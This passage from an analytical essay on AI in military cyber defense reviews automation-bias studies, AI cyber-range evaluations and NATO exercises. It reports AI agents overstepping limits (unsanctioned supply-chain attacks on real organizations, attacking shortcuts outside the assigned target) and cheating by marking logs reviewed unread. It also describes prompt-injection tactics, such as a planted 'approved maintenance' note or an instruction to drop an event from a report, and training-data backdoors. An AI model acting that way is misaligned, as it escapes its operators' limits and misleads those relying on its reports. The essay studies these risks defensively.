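A small study of language models also had mixed results. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave the same security tasks to two focus groups of master's students, 11 working unaided and 10 who could use any language model. The students with a model did better on most easy and medium tasks. For example, 88% of them correctly judged one message to be legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided group. On some hard questions, such as matching defenses to threats, the models seem to have misled them.

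Students who used a model also gave more similar answers. Their answers were usually more thorough but left out some practical ideas that unaided students had, such as logging in by fingerprint. If analysts at all thirty of the headquarters' sites used the same model, they might overlook the same things.

Pekaric and colleagues also found that students who scored higher on a questionnaire about resilience, the ability to recover from stress, did better, especially with a model. They suggest that resilient people make better use of AI. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from 10 students whose resilience scores were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30. With only 21 students in total, all of these results are at most suggestive.

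### Remedies

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the best-supported ways to reduce over-reliance. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, such methods have reduced automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations have. Explanations can even make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In five studies with 731 people in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. An explanation that points to one file on the pump server might therefore help soldiers who can check that file, but a 5,000-word case that they have no time to check might persuade them without helping them catch errors.

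These methods do not always work. Three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among those less inclined to effortful thinking. Asking people why the AI might be wrong has also worked. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective methods frustrating, and that too much interruption can hurt performance.

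They also take time. If an analyst spends an extra five minutes on each 20-minute case writing down her own view first, she can review only 19 cases in a shift instead of 24. A headquarters could save the method for cases where a mistake would be serious, such as the pump server.

Deciding before seeing the agent's verdict cannot help with a report that nobody reads. To catch wrongly cleared reports, analysts could be shown the cleared reports without a verdict. In the 1,000-report example, analysts who saw verdicts only on the flagged reports might find about 87 threats, more than under any scheme in the table. This assumes that they would not guess that a missing verdict meant the agent had cleared the report, and they would still have to read all 1,000. Mixing 100 randomly chosen cleared reports into the flagged ones would require less reading, but those 100 would contain only about two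 threats, so the sample would be more useful for estimating what the agent misses than for catching it.

Training could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine cases involving Tesla cars, airliners and Army and Navy air defenses, and argue that organizations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. The experiments suggest that instructors could show soldiers real test results for the AI, since the cadets paid attention to how well-tested an adviser was. Instructors could also include threats wrongly labeled harmless in exercises from the start, so that soldiers do not learn to treat that label as final.

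Few of these remedies have been tested well on security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how an AI's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of mistake is much more serious than another. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a trial of four styles of explanation with 12 analysts and 12 students. Each person judged only four alerts per style, and a trial this small could detect only large differences.

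### From civilian analysts to military teams

Only the West Point study above tested people in military training, and its cadets looked at pictures of aircraft rather than defending a network. Microsoft's trial mainly found that analysts are too ready to believe an AI that says a threat is harmless. This probably applies to military analysts too, because they sort similar material under similar pressure. The 46% figure is much less likely to carry over. Soldiers might do better because of their training, or worse if they are exhausted or reluctant to question a higher headquarters. The cadets' session typically took 12 minutes, whereas a cyber protection team may have to stay alert for weeks.

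The experiments also tested people one at a time, but in Bass and Shives's proposal, an analyst at headquarters reviews the AI's account before soldiers receive it. The soldiers may assume that the analyst has checked everything, while the analyst counts on the soldiers to verify it, so the two checks together could be weaker than one careful check. Labeling a message as AI-generated would probably not make soldiers more skeptical, because the cadets switched about equally often for AI and human advisers (6.5% and 6.1%).

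Armed forces could run such experiments themselves. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues describe a 2022 trial in which three of six teams, chosen at random, received an AI agent to help defend a simulated power network. Six teams are too few to settle much, because even if the three with the agent had taken the top three places, that result would have had a 1 in 20 chance of happening by luck.

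Testing individuals would be easier. If each person were given one threat that the AI had wrongly cleared, an army would need about 40 people who saw the AI's verdicts and 40 who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Microsoft found. Those 80 people are fewer than two full teams of the Cyber Mission Force.

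## Tests of AI systems on cyber tasks

Experiments on analysts measure how well people use an AI's output. Other tests measure what the AI can do alone, often on a cyber range, a simulated network for practice and testing.

### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a cyber range named Zero Energy. The range imitates a company network that follows many good security practices, and AISI did not deliberately add a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

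*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a 75% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time. At the median price, one run against each of the headquarters' thirty sites would cost an opponent about $5,000.

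Irregular, a company that worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, also tested it on real products. In one set of 226 challenges, the model received a goal, such as running its own code on a system, and current software or hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. It solved none of the hardest challenges, and none of its attacks succeeded against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the result on Zero Energy, because a network has many machines and settings, and an intruder may need only one mistake among them.

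| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs (AISI) | None solved | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Real products (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | No result |
| Long attacks in several stages (Irregular) | 27% | 59% | No result |
| Short network attacks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% | No result |
| Avoiding detection (Irregular) | 51% | 52% | No result |

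The last row matters most for the port. GPT-6 Astra was much better at attacking than its predecessor but no better at avoiding detection, at least on Irregular's small set of tasks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy did not properly test the model's ability to avoid detection, because no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with it.

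In July, AISI acknowledged that its ranges at the time had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. A real intruder who sets off an alert may lose months of work, as Maschmeyer's theory predicts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, partly for this reason. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already broken. If the soldiers at the port clean up only part of an intrusion, the next intruder's agent might start from what is left.

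An opponent might not be able to get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, but could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. The gap may not hold, because AISI made the estimate before testing whether open-weight models could repeat the large jumps of spring 2026.

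### Whether a trained model can work alone

AI models are able to operate independently after training, contrary to Bass and Shives's statement that they cannot. GPT-6.2 Astra worked without human guidance in runs that typically lasted 15 hours, and it found routes into the network that AISI had not put there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates even the earlier model as able, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

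Such claims also date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models then beat the trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure them properly, even with its longest tasks, of up to 12 hours. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, also completed a 32-step attack on a small, undefended network in 6 of 10 attempts. About half a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on a much better protected network.

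Bass and Shives's statement is easier to defend if it claims only that people must still set a model's goals and limits. In its tests, AISI chose the target, supplied the tools and defined success. At the port, someone would still have to tell the model that the fuel matters more than the payroll, and decide what risks to accept.

People also have to watch for actions that nobody asked for. AISI ran seven models on two ranges 122 times and found that some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations outside the test. One model, Claude Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means compromising software or services that the target depends on.

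The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are more likely to stay within their assigned limits. OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking problems and placed a shortcut outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI warns that a score of zero on its test does not prove that the model will stay within limits elsewhere. A commander should therefore test an agent on the kind of network where it will work, and restrict what it can reach even if it passes.

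### Finding an intruder in the records

There is less public evidence on defense, and it is older. In April 2026, the security vendor Simbian asked 11 models to find attacks in realistic network records, and none passed, according to Security Today (2026). The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker behavior. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so today's best would probably score higher.

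Still, there is a reason to expect detection to lag behind attack. An attacking model gets quick feedback on whether an attempt worked and can try something else, while a model searching the port's logs gets no signal when it overlooks the wrong passwords entered on the generator. Finding 46% of the evidence might be enough to detect the intruder but not to remove him.

Models do better at defensive work that resembles attacking. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a test version of their own cloud platform. They found and fixed several weaknesses, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff could confirm such a weakness by trying to exploit it, whereas a suspicion about past logins is harder to confirm.

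In forensic triage, analysts decide after an alert which machines and files to examine closely. Blackard's *From Alert to Evidence* (2026), a paper from the training organization SANS on AI agents for this work, starts from the view that their usefulness is still uncertain. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that many organizations leave almost half of all alerts uninvestigated. An agent that found only half of the threats among those alerts would be an improvement, provided that nobody assumed the alerts it didn't flag were safe.

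### When one machine relies on another

The AI at headquarters would rarely work from raw data alone. Scanners and filters would process much of the data first, and the AI would have to judge how reliable their output is.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked a language model to judge whether functions, which are short pieces of a program, were safe. The functions came in pairs, one with a security flaw and the other after programmers had repaired it. The model also received notes from an analysis tool about the safety checks in the code, and in some trials Liu and Gao made these notes false. A false assurance described a missing check as present, and a false alarm described an existing check as missing. The model could have verified either by reading the code it was given.

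Across 16,572 audits with 11 model versions from four companies, true notes about the code barely helped. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances cut the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models in a follow-up. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

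Bono's phishing trial found much the same in people, who missed many of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared but were not significantly worse on its false alarms. The reason is probably similar too, since readers know what to look for when they check an alarm but have no reason to check what the agent has cleared.

This similarity weakens a chain of checks. Suppose 1,000 threats reach the port, and a scanner, the AI and an analyst would each independently miss 20% of them. The scanner misses 200, the AI misses 40 of those, and the analyst misses 8 of the 40. Now suppose that the AI and the analyst each tend to accept a "clean" verdict from the step before, and so miss 60% of the threats that reach them. The AI then misses 120 of the scanner's 200, and the analyst misses 72 of the 120. Nine times as many threats get through, even though each of the three steps would still miss only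 20% if it worked alone. The soldiers would see three agreeing verdicts and have no way of knowing that the AI's and the analyst's depended on the scanner's.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably fix the problem. The best instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new data. A separate step worked better, in which a model compared each note with the code and the auditing model was then shown which notes were false. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

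Liu and Gao tested isolated functions in two programming languages, so the effect could be much larger or smaller on network logs. But headquarters could adopt the same remedy with little effort. Before the AI writes its account, a separate process could check every "clean" verdict about an important machine, such as the pump server, against the raw records.

### How an opponent could mislead headquarters

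An opponent who knows that headquarters relies on AI could make it give false assurances by feeding false data into the records the AI reads, corrupting its training data, or hiding instructions in documents it processes.

False data are hard to keep out because intruders' own actions create some of the logs. Intruders can also forge entries to provoke a harmful response. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) warns that attackers can manipulate automated responses to disrupt an organization's work, and recommends limits on what those responses may do.

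One possible defense is to test the system constantly with problems whose answers are known. Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, simulated a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI agent and a human analyst, any of which an opponent could compromise. The command center mixed "bait tasks" with the real work, then repaired or replaced any member that failed them. The paper reports a mission success rate under heavy attack of about 80% in one part and 60% in another, so the exact benefit is unclear, though the version without these defenses did far worse. The simulation did not involve defending a network. For the port, headquarters could plant a few fake intrusions in the logs each day. This would reveal a failing AI and give a rough estimate of its recall, which is otherwise hard to measure.

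Bait works less well against poisoned training data. An opponent can use such data to make a model behave normally until it meets a particular cue, which the defenders' bait is unlikely to contain. Research by AISI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this poisoning may be easier than experts had believed. Wan and colleagues propose keeping spare AI agents ready and retraining a compromised agent on trusted data, but someone has to notice the problem first. Checking where training data comes from is therefore more important for this threat than for the others.

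Hidden instructions work because a language model processes data and orders as the same kind of text. A captured document, for example, might contain a sentence addressed to the AI. Developers have made a lot of progress against such attacks. When OpenAI tested its models on the company Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,810 attacks, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, agents found a message board with instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

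Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise describes it as the company's most robust model yet against hidden instructions, as measured by an external benchmark. However, the model accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. An intruder might exploit this by leaving a note about "approved maintenance" on the pump server.

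Even a low failure rate can let many attacks through at a headquarters that reads everything. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for an older model. At those rates, if an opponent planted 10,000 documents containing such attacks, about 21 would succeed against the newer model and 377 against the older one. A capable state might do better than these figures suggest, because real opponents keep looking for new attacks and fit them to a particular target, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

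These benchmarks also focus on visible harm, such as stolen or deleted data. At headquarters, an opponent might only want the AI to leave one event out of its report. Every sentence in the report would still be accurate, so the analyst would see nothing wrong and approve it. As a partial defense, ordinary software, which cannot follow instructions in a document, could list all activity on the most important machines and send the list to the analyst with the AI's report.

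### One model for every unit

If all thirty sites depend on one model at headquarters, an opponent who evades it at one site can probably evade it at all of them. Suppose the opponent uses the same trick everywhere and any given model has a 20% chance of missing it. With thirty independent models, about six sites would miss the trick, and the number would nearly always be between two and ten. The other sites would raise the alarm, and headquarters could warn everyone. With one shared model, there is an 80% chance that every site detects the trick and a 20% chance that none does. The average number of misses is the same, but if the shared model misses the trick, no site can raise the alarm.

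Real errors would fall between these extremes because the sites' logs differ. Buying models from several companies would help less than the arithmetic suggests, since Liu and Gao found that models from four companies were all susceptible to false assurances. A different kind of check would probably help more, such as simple fixed rules running on the kit a cyber protection team carries.

Sharing one model also has the advantage that headquarters can correct an error once for everyone, rather than in thirty separate models. The best compromise may be to share the model but not rely on it alone to analyze the logs.

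### Cheating in teams of agents

A headquarters might use hundreds of agents that divide the work and read one another's results. Errors could then spread between agents as well as from headquarters to the units. One such error is cheating, or getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by marking a log "reviewed" without reading it.

In July, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the first cheat is a real possibility in cyber work. One of the agents at headquarters might mark the generator's logs as reviewed without opening them, and the others could see that the system accepted this. If they copied it, many of the thirty sites could have unsupported "clean" verdicts by morning. Both models and people are worst at catching false assurances like these.

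How readily agents would copy one another is less clear. In 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the hacking problems with the tempting shortcut, OpenAI found that the model speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, did so in under 4% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol also often obeyed the messages on the planted message board, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model therefore seems much harder to draw into misbehavior, but neither test let an agent see a teammate cheat and get away with it.

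An army that wanted to give agents roles in its cyber protection teams would have to test whole groups before use, with a cheating agent planted among them, because testing each agent alone would not reveal whether cheating spreads. It could also limit what agents see of one another's work, so that fewer of them see the cheating. But an agent that cannot see the others' findings cannot connect an intrusion at a port with one at an air base. As a compromise, the army could let agents share evidence, such as a suspicious address, but not their methods or scores, though it would need to test that arrangement too.

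Random inspections would also help. If agents had faked their reviews of 50 out of 1,000 logs, an inspector who reopened 60 of the logs at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If other agents had copied the cheat, correcting that one log would not be enough. Headquarters would have to recheck the work of every agent that could have seen the cheat, and perhaps restart those agents without any memory of it.

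## Military exercises with AI planners and agents

In most tests on cyber ranges, the tester chooses the target and records whether the AI breaks in. Headquarters staff, however, have to work out from someone else's orders what to defend, in what order and with how many people. Armed forces practice this in exercises, and some have recently begun to include AI.

### AI-written plans for Locked Shields

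The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, runs an annual exercise called Locked Shields, in which teams defend the networks of a fictional country against live attacks. More than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part in 2025. The 17 defending teams all received the same scenario, rules of engagement and operations order, so Sarjakivi and Moilanen could compare many human plans with AI-written plans for the same task. Their paper, *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, looks mainly at which systems to protect first, and how many people to use and how to organize them.

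They built five AI agents, each with more help than the one before:

- Agent 1 received a simple instruction.
- Agent 2 received a detailed instruction that followed published advice on prompting.
- Agent 3 could also search a store of documents for relevant passages.
- Agent 4 also had background information that the researchers had selected by hand and put directly into its instructions.
- Agent 5 also had a "Wargamer" tool, which looked for weaknesses in a plan, and revised the plan in response.

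Each agent ran on three models. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, runs in data centers. The other two, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528, are open models that an army can run offline on its own hardware. Sarjakivi and Moilanen ran each of the 15 combinations of agent and model three times and kept the most complete and coherent plan.

Three experts then judged the 15 plans. Each had led their country's team at Locked Shields and written its plan. They scored each AI plan from 1 to 10 and answered yes, partly or no to three questions: whether a team could carry it out, whether its priorities were reasonable and whether its use of people was reasonable.

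Agent 4 did best, scoring 7 out of 10 overall and 80% for whether a team could carry out the plan (two experts answering yes and one answering partly would give 83%). When it ran on GPT-5, it got full marks for its priorities. All the other agents invented some of the systems to be defended or left some out. Even Agent 5, which started from Agent 4's answer, focused too much on technical details, some of them invented, and no longer listed every system. Sarjakivi and Moilanen think it had too much information and strayed from the original task.

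The agents were much worse at staffing. Their plans differed from those of the human teams in several ways:

| | AI plans | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Size | On average 85% below the human average | High-performing teams were 23% below the average |
| Organized by defended system or as a matrix | 33% | The most common approach |
| Several layers of command | Under 7% | Over 81% |

Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest that the models were trained on old information, since Locked Shields teams have grown more than tenfold in ten years. The small teams also help explain the missing layers of command, because 30 people need fewer managers than 200.

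### What the plans show about headquarters

A score of 7 is hard to interpret because the experts did not score any human plans. The average team at Locked Shields might have earned a 5 or a 9. Keeping the best of three runs also inflates the AI's score, especially since its answers varied a lot between runs. If an agent had a 40% chance of writing a good plan each time, the best of three would be good 78% of the time. A headquarters could also run its AI three times, but it would need someone who could recognize the best plan.

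Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that AI can significantly speed up planning, but they do not report how long the agents or the human teams took. The conclusion is plausible because a model can draft a plan in minutes, though the whole staff would save less time than the drafting speed suggests. If planners normally need eight hours, but with AI spend two hours selecting background information, ten minutes waiting for the draft and three hours checking it, they save about a third of their time.

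Bass and Shives want AI to sort information so that people can judge the result, but the best agent in this study depended on people to do some of that sorting first by selecting its background information. For the port, someone would have to know that the ships' arrival date belonged in the instructions. Newer models can probably cope with more material. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and in April 2026 a CCDCOE representative discussing lessons from Locked Shields 2026 described language models as a "massive force multiplier" for attackers and defenders that had not existed in its current form a year earlier (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*). The representative gave no measurements.

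Agent 5's failure has a simpler remedy. A human planner could decide which of a wargame tool's criticisms to accept, and ordinary software could check that every system named in the order still appears in the revised plan.

The staffing results matter more for an operational headquarters, because one of its main jobs is matching requests for protection to limited resources. An AI can learn the mission from an order, but not necessarily that two specialists are on leave or that the best malware analyst can't work with the team leader. Sarjakivi and Moilanen also did not give the agents the teams' standard procedures, because these differ from team to team. A headquarters could supply both the procedures and an up-to-date staff list, so the AI might do better there than in the study.

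A plan that differs from what most teams did may still be sound. With 4,000 participants in the exercise, the 17 teams averaged at most about 235 people each, and a team 85% smaller would have at most about 35. US Cyber Mission Force teams have about 47 people each, so the AI's figure was probably closer to the size of a real unit. Countries may bring extra people to Locked Shields simply to train them.

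Another weakness of the comparison is that Sarjakivi and Moilanen did not have the human teams' plans. They reconstructed the main decisions from after-action reports, in which most teams explained their approach, and they acknowledge that these reports gave an incomplete picture. Teams write such reports after they know how the exercise ended, so they may describe a lucky improvisation as the plan or leave out an idea that failed. The study therefore cannot show which options the planners rejected or how good their plans looked before the first attack. It also cannot show whether the AI's plans would have worked, because no team carried them out.

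Sarjakivi and Moilanen also propose a larger system of six agents that would plan an operation, follow its progress and write the report afterwards. All of its software could run on one computer without an outside connection. Since gpt-oss-120b was one of the two best models in the study, a small unit with the right hardware could perhaps have its own AI planner. That weakens Bass and Shives's argument that AI needs the power and connections of a headquarters, at least for planning, which involves far less data than searching 60 million events.

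They warn, however, against combining three things in one agent: access to secret data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An intruder could then plant an instruction that makes the agent send him the secrets. AI at headquarters would have access to secret intelligence and read logs that contain entries written by the intruder. The safest choice would be to remove its ability to send messages and have the analyst send them to the units, though this would cause some delay.

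### Crossed Swords

Crossed Swords, another CCDCOE exercise, is closer to the arrangement that Bass and Shives propose, because it trains headquarters and small units together. Dall and Hladky, who directed the 2025 exercise, describe it in *Exercise Crossed Swords*. About 240 people from 40 nations took part. Two cyber headquarters planned offensive and defensive operations with help from legal advisers, and worked with special operations forces, offensive cyber units and teams that hunted for intruders.

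The organizers also ran a first experiment with AI. They ran open models on their own server, which had limited computing power, and gave the models the exercise documents, NATO's planning directive and its doctrine for cyber operations. The participants planned first without AI and then with it. Dall and Hladky report that the AI took seconds to produce results that people would have needed several hours to compile. They add that users need expertise to ask the right question and to find errors and gaps in the answer.

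They give no scores for the plans and no figures for the time spent checking them. The order of the experiment would also make any comparison difficult, because the participants had already worked through the problem once before they used AI and would probably have planned faster and better the second time without it. Having one headquarters use AI in the first round and the other in the second would have separated the effect of AI from that of practice, though two headquarters would still have provided only weak evidence. One participant, quoted by the Department of Defense, thought that "tactical AI-assisted execution" helped make the exercise feel less like a training scenario.

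AI had a larger part in the next exercise, held in Tallinn from November 2 to 6, 2026. According to Spider's Web's *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (2026), more than 250 specialists from over 40 countries attended, and the exercise had a separate training track for AI agents for the first time. Participants built agents, used them in the simulated conflict and evaluated them. They used locally run models and Daybreak, a program through which OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models. Kovacs's *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026) describes the exercise as joint training for cyber operations and kinetic operations, which use physical force. InoSMI's *Учения у границ России* (2026), a Russian state-media translation of an American article, reports that special operations units took part.

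The organizers stressed human oversight, and Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, also reports an emphasis on keeping people in charge. But neither Zorz nor Spider's Web reports who approved the agents' actions, whether they did so before or after each action, or how well the agents performed.

Those details matter because "human oversight" covers very different arrangements. Spider's Web explains that a specialist can give an agent a series of tasks and then assess its results. Checking the results afterwards is enough when the agent is looking for flaws in a piece of code, since a bad result does no harm until someone uses it. It is not enough when the agent is inside an opponent's network, because an early mistake may expose the operation before anyone sees the results.

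The organizers could settle much of this by publishing how many actions the agents proposed, how many the operators refused and how long the agents waited for an answer. If operators approved all of 500 proposals, either the agents were excellent or the operators had stopped checking. Planting ten bad proposals among the 500 would help show which was true.

The mix of local and remote models would also make Crossed Swords a good place to study where AI should be located. Organizers could cut a unit's connection halfway through the exercise and measure how much worse the unit did with only a local model. If the difference was small, there would be less reason to make units depend on a headquarters for this kind of work.

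A team from Canada's cyber command also demonstrated an AI tool for cyber analysis at CWIX 2025, a NATO exercise in Poland (Daniel, 2026). In *CAFCYBERCOM showcases new AI cyber tool at NATO exercise*, Daniel, the command's public affairs officer, reports that the demonstration earned international recognition. That recognition is a reason for other countries to try the tool, but it does not measure how many threats the tool finds.

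### The 179th team and Aegis-4

The 179th Cyber Protection Team's training resembled the example of the port. According to DVIDS, the team practiced defending systems used to plan deployments, run aviation and logistics, and support medical care. Soldiers also used Google's Gemini to break down complex planning problems and draft plans for managing risk.

The Army says its commanders kept the authority to decide because soldiers reviewed all of the output. Reviewing a plan may be easier than reviewing a filtered set of logs, because the soldiers have the order in front of them and can check whether the plan leaves anything out. But the Army's account does not include how many errors they found, how often they changed a draft or how much time they saved. If soldiers had changed a third of the drafts, that would suggest that the review was necessary and that they took it seriously, whereas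 no changes could mean either that the model was good or that the review was careless.

Major Gabrielle Nesburg, an Air Force intelligence and cyber officer, has tried to use AI earlier in the process, before anyone collects the data. While a fellow at Carnegie Mellon University, she developed a prototype called Aegis-4. Nesburg thinks that defenders usually have enough data but are not clear about what they are trying to find out. A team with a vague aim, such as "find malicious activity", collects too much data and may still miss the data it needs. Weingartner (2026), in *Agentic AI Analysis from a CMIST National Security Fellow*, describes the four agents in Aegis-4, which would divide the work at the port roughly like this:

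1. The first agent describes the setting of the operation. At the port, it would note that the ships need fuel, that the pumps need electricity, and that the backup generator supplies it if the grid fails.
2. The second turns the mission into questions whose answers would affect a decision, known as intelligence requirements. One might be whether an intruder is trying to gain control of the generator.
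3. The third works out what an intruder would do and which data would reveal it. Someone guessing passwords, for example, would leave failed logins on the generator's controller.
4. The fourth checks that sensors are in the right places to collect those data.

If this worked, it could solve the problem of the eleven wrong passwords. With a requirement about the generator already in place, the filter could keep failed logins there as relevant even though they looked ordinary, and the soldiers would not have to think of asking for them later.

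Later agents depend on earlier ones, though. If the first agent omits the generator, the second will produce no questions about it, the third will not search for signs of an attack on it and the fourth will not report that it lacks a sensor. If each agent handled a given system correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would do so only about 66% of the time. The incomplete lists that AI produced for Locked Shields are this kind of mistake. A person who knows the port should therefore check the first agent's list, which is short, before the other agents start work.

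Nesburg tested Aegis-4 against manual planning at an event of US Cyber Command's AI Task Force, where defensive operators and analysts used their traditional methods alongside the prototype. The comparison makes this a better design than a simple demonstration, but Weingartner reports no results. The military leaders whom Nesburg briefed on Aegis-4 asked mainly how to validate its output, how people would keep overseeing it and how it would perform in real conditions. Nesburg was due to move to Cyber Command's intelligence directorate, where she could pursue those questions with real missions.

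### Exercises and experiments

Exercises can reveal problems that don't arise when one person sorts emails alone. For example, a headquarters might send a correct warning to a unit whose members are asleep, or a legal adviser might stop an operation that the AI had planned in a minute. Analysts, commanders, lawyers and soldiers have to work together at Crossed Swords, so an observer could see whether headquarters staff and unit members each leave the checking to the other.

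Experiments such as Microsoft's phishing trial are much better than exercises at showing what caused a result, because they assign the AI at random. If a team with AI wins an exercise, it may just have had better people. Randomly giving eight of the 17 Locked Shields teams an AI planner would help. If the planner had no effect, the chance of those eight teams taking the top eight places would be 1 in 24,310. But national teams differ so much in skill and size that a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed.

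Exercises also have an advantage over real operations because the organizers' own attackers know every intrusion they have carried out and can count the ones that the defenders and their AI missed. This makes recall as easy to calculate as precision.

The measured recall might not hold in ordinary work. Participants in Locked Shields 2026 trained against real-time attacks for three days, and they all knew attacks were coming. A port's staff may watch a quiet network for months, which is when people are most likely to accept a "clean" verdict without checking it.

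A tabletop exercise, in which people discuss a scenario without operating a network, provides even less evidence of how well AI works. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the Army invited 14 senior executives from technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on April 27, 2026. In the scenario, an opponent used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The participants had to suggest existing AI tools that could help, and some of their companies sell such tools. The scenario assumed that people were too slow, so the exercise could not test whether they were.

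The discussion still helped identify obstacles inside the Army, such as old systems and policy gaps. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product. He distinguished human speed, machine speed and "organizational speed". An AI that writes a plan in ten minutes saves little time if the plan then waits two days for a signature.

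The Army hoped to start testing promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Such trials, or a future Crossed Swords, could plant errors in the AI's reports, which was the best feature of the experiments. Organizers could remove one real intrusion from each report, let a random half of the units search the events that the AI had dropped, and count how many units in each half found the missing intrusion. Units would have to work on separate copies of the network so that the first to find it could not warn the rest. The organizers would also have to accept that some participants would spend part of an expensive training week following a deliberately wrong report.

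## What armed forces report from systems in use

Army Cyber Command uses AI to search real military networks every day. This is the closest working example of what Bass and Shives propose, because an operational headquarters gathers the data, software picks out likely threats and cyber teams deal with them. But the teams mostly defend the Army's own networks over good connections. Even excellent results there would not show how well soldiers in hiding could work from a 500-character message.

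### Gabriel Nimbus, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT

Gabriel Nimbus, the Army's central store of network data, is older than NimbusAI, the AI that now searches it. *Characterization and Analysis of Army Cyber Data* (Buttrey, 2018) described operators who examined "windows" of an enormous flow of data. They missed whatever lay outside those windows, so the fair comparison for NimbusAI is a person who reads only parts of the data.

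The Army has since doubled Gabriel Nimbus's storage and the number of devices that send it logs almost in real time, according to *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*, published by AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. Cyber protection teams take a portable kit to a suspected intrusion or connect remotely, and some of the data they collect also goes into the store, Federal News Network reports.

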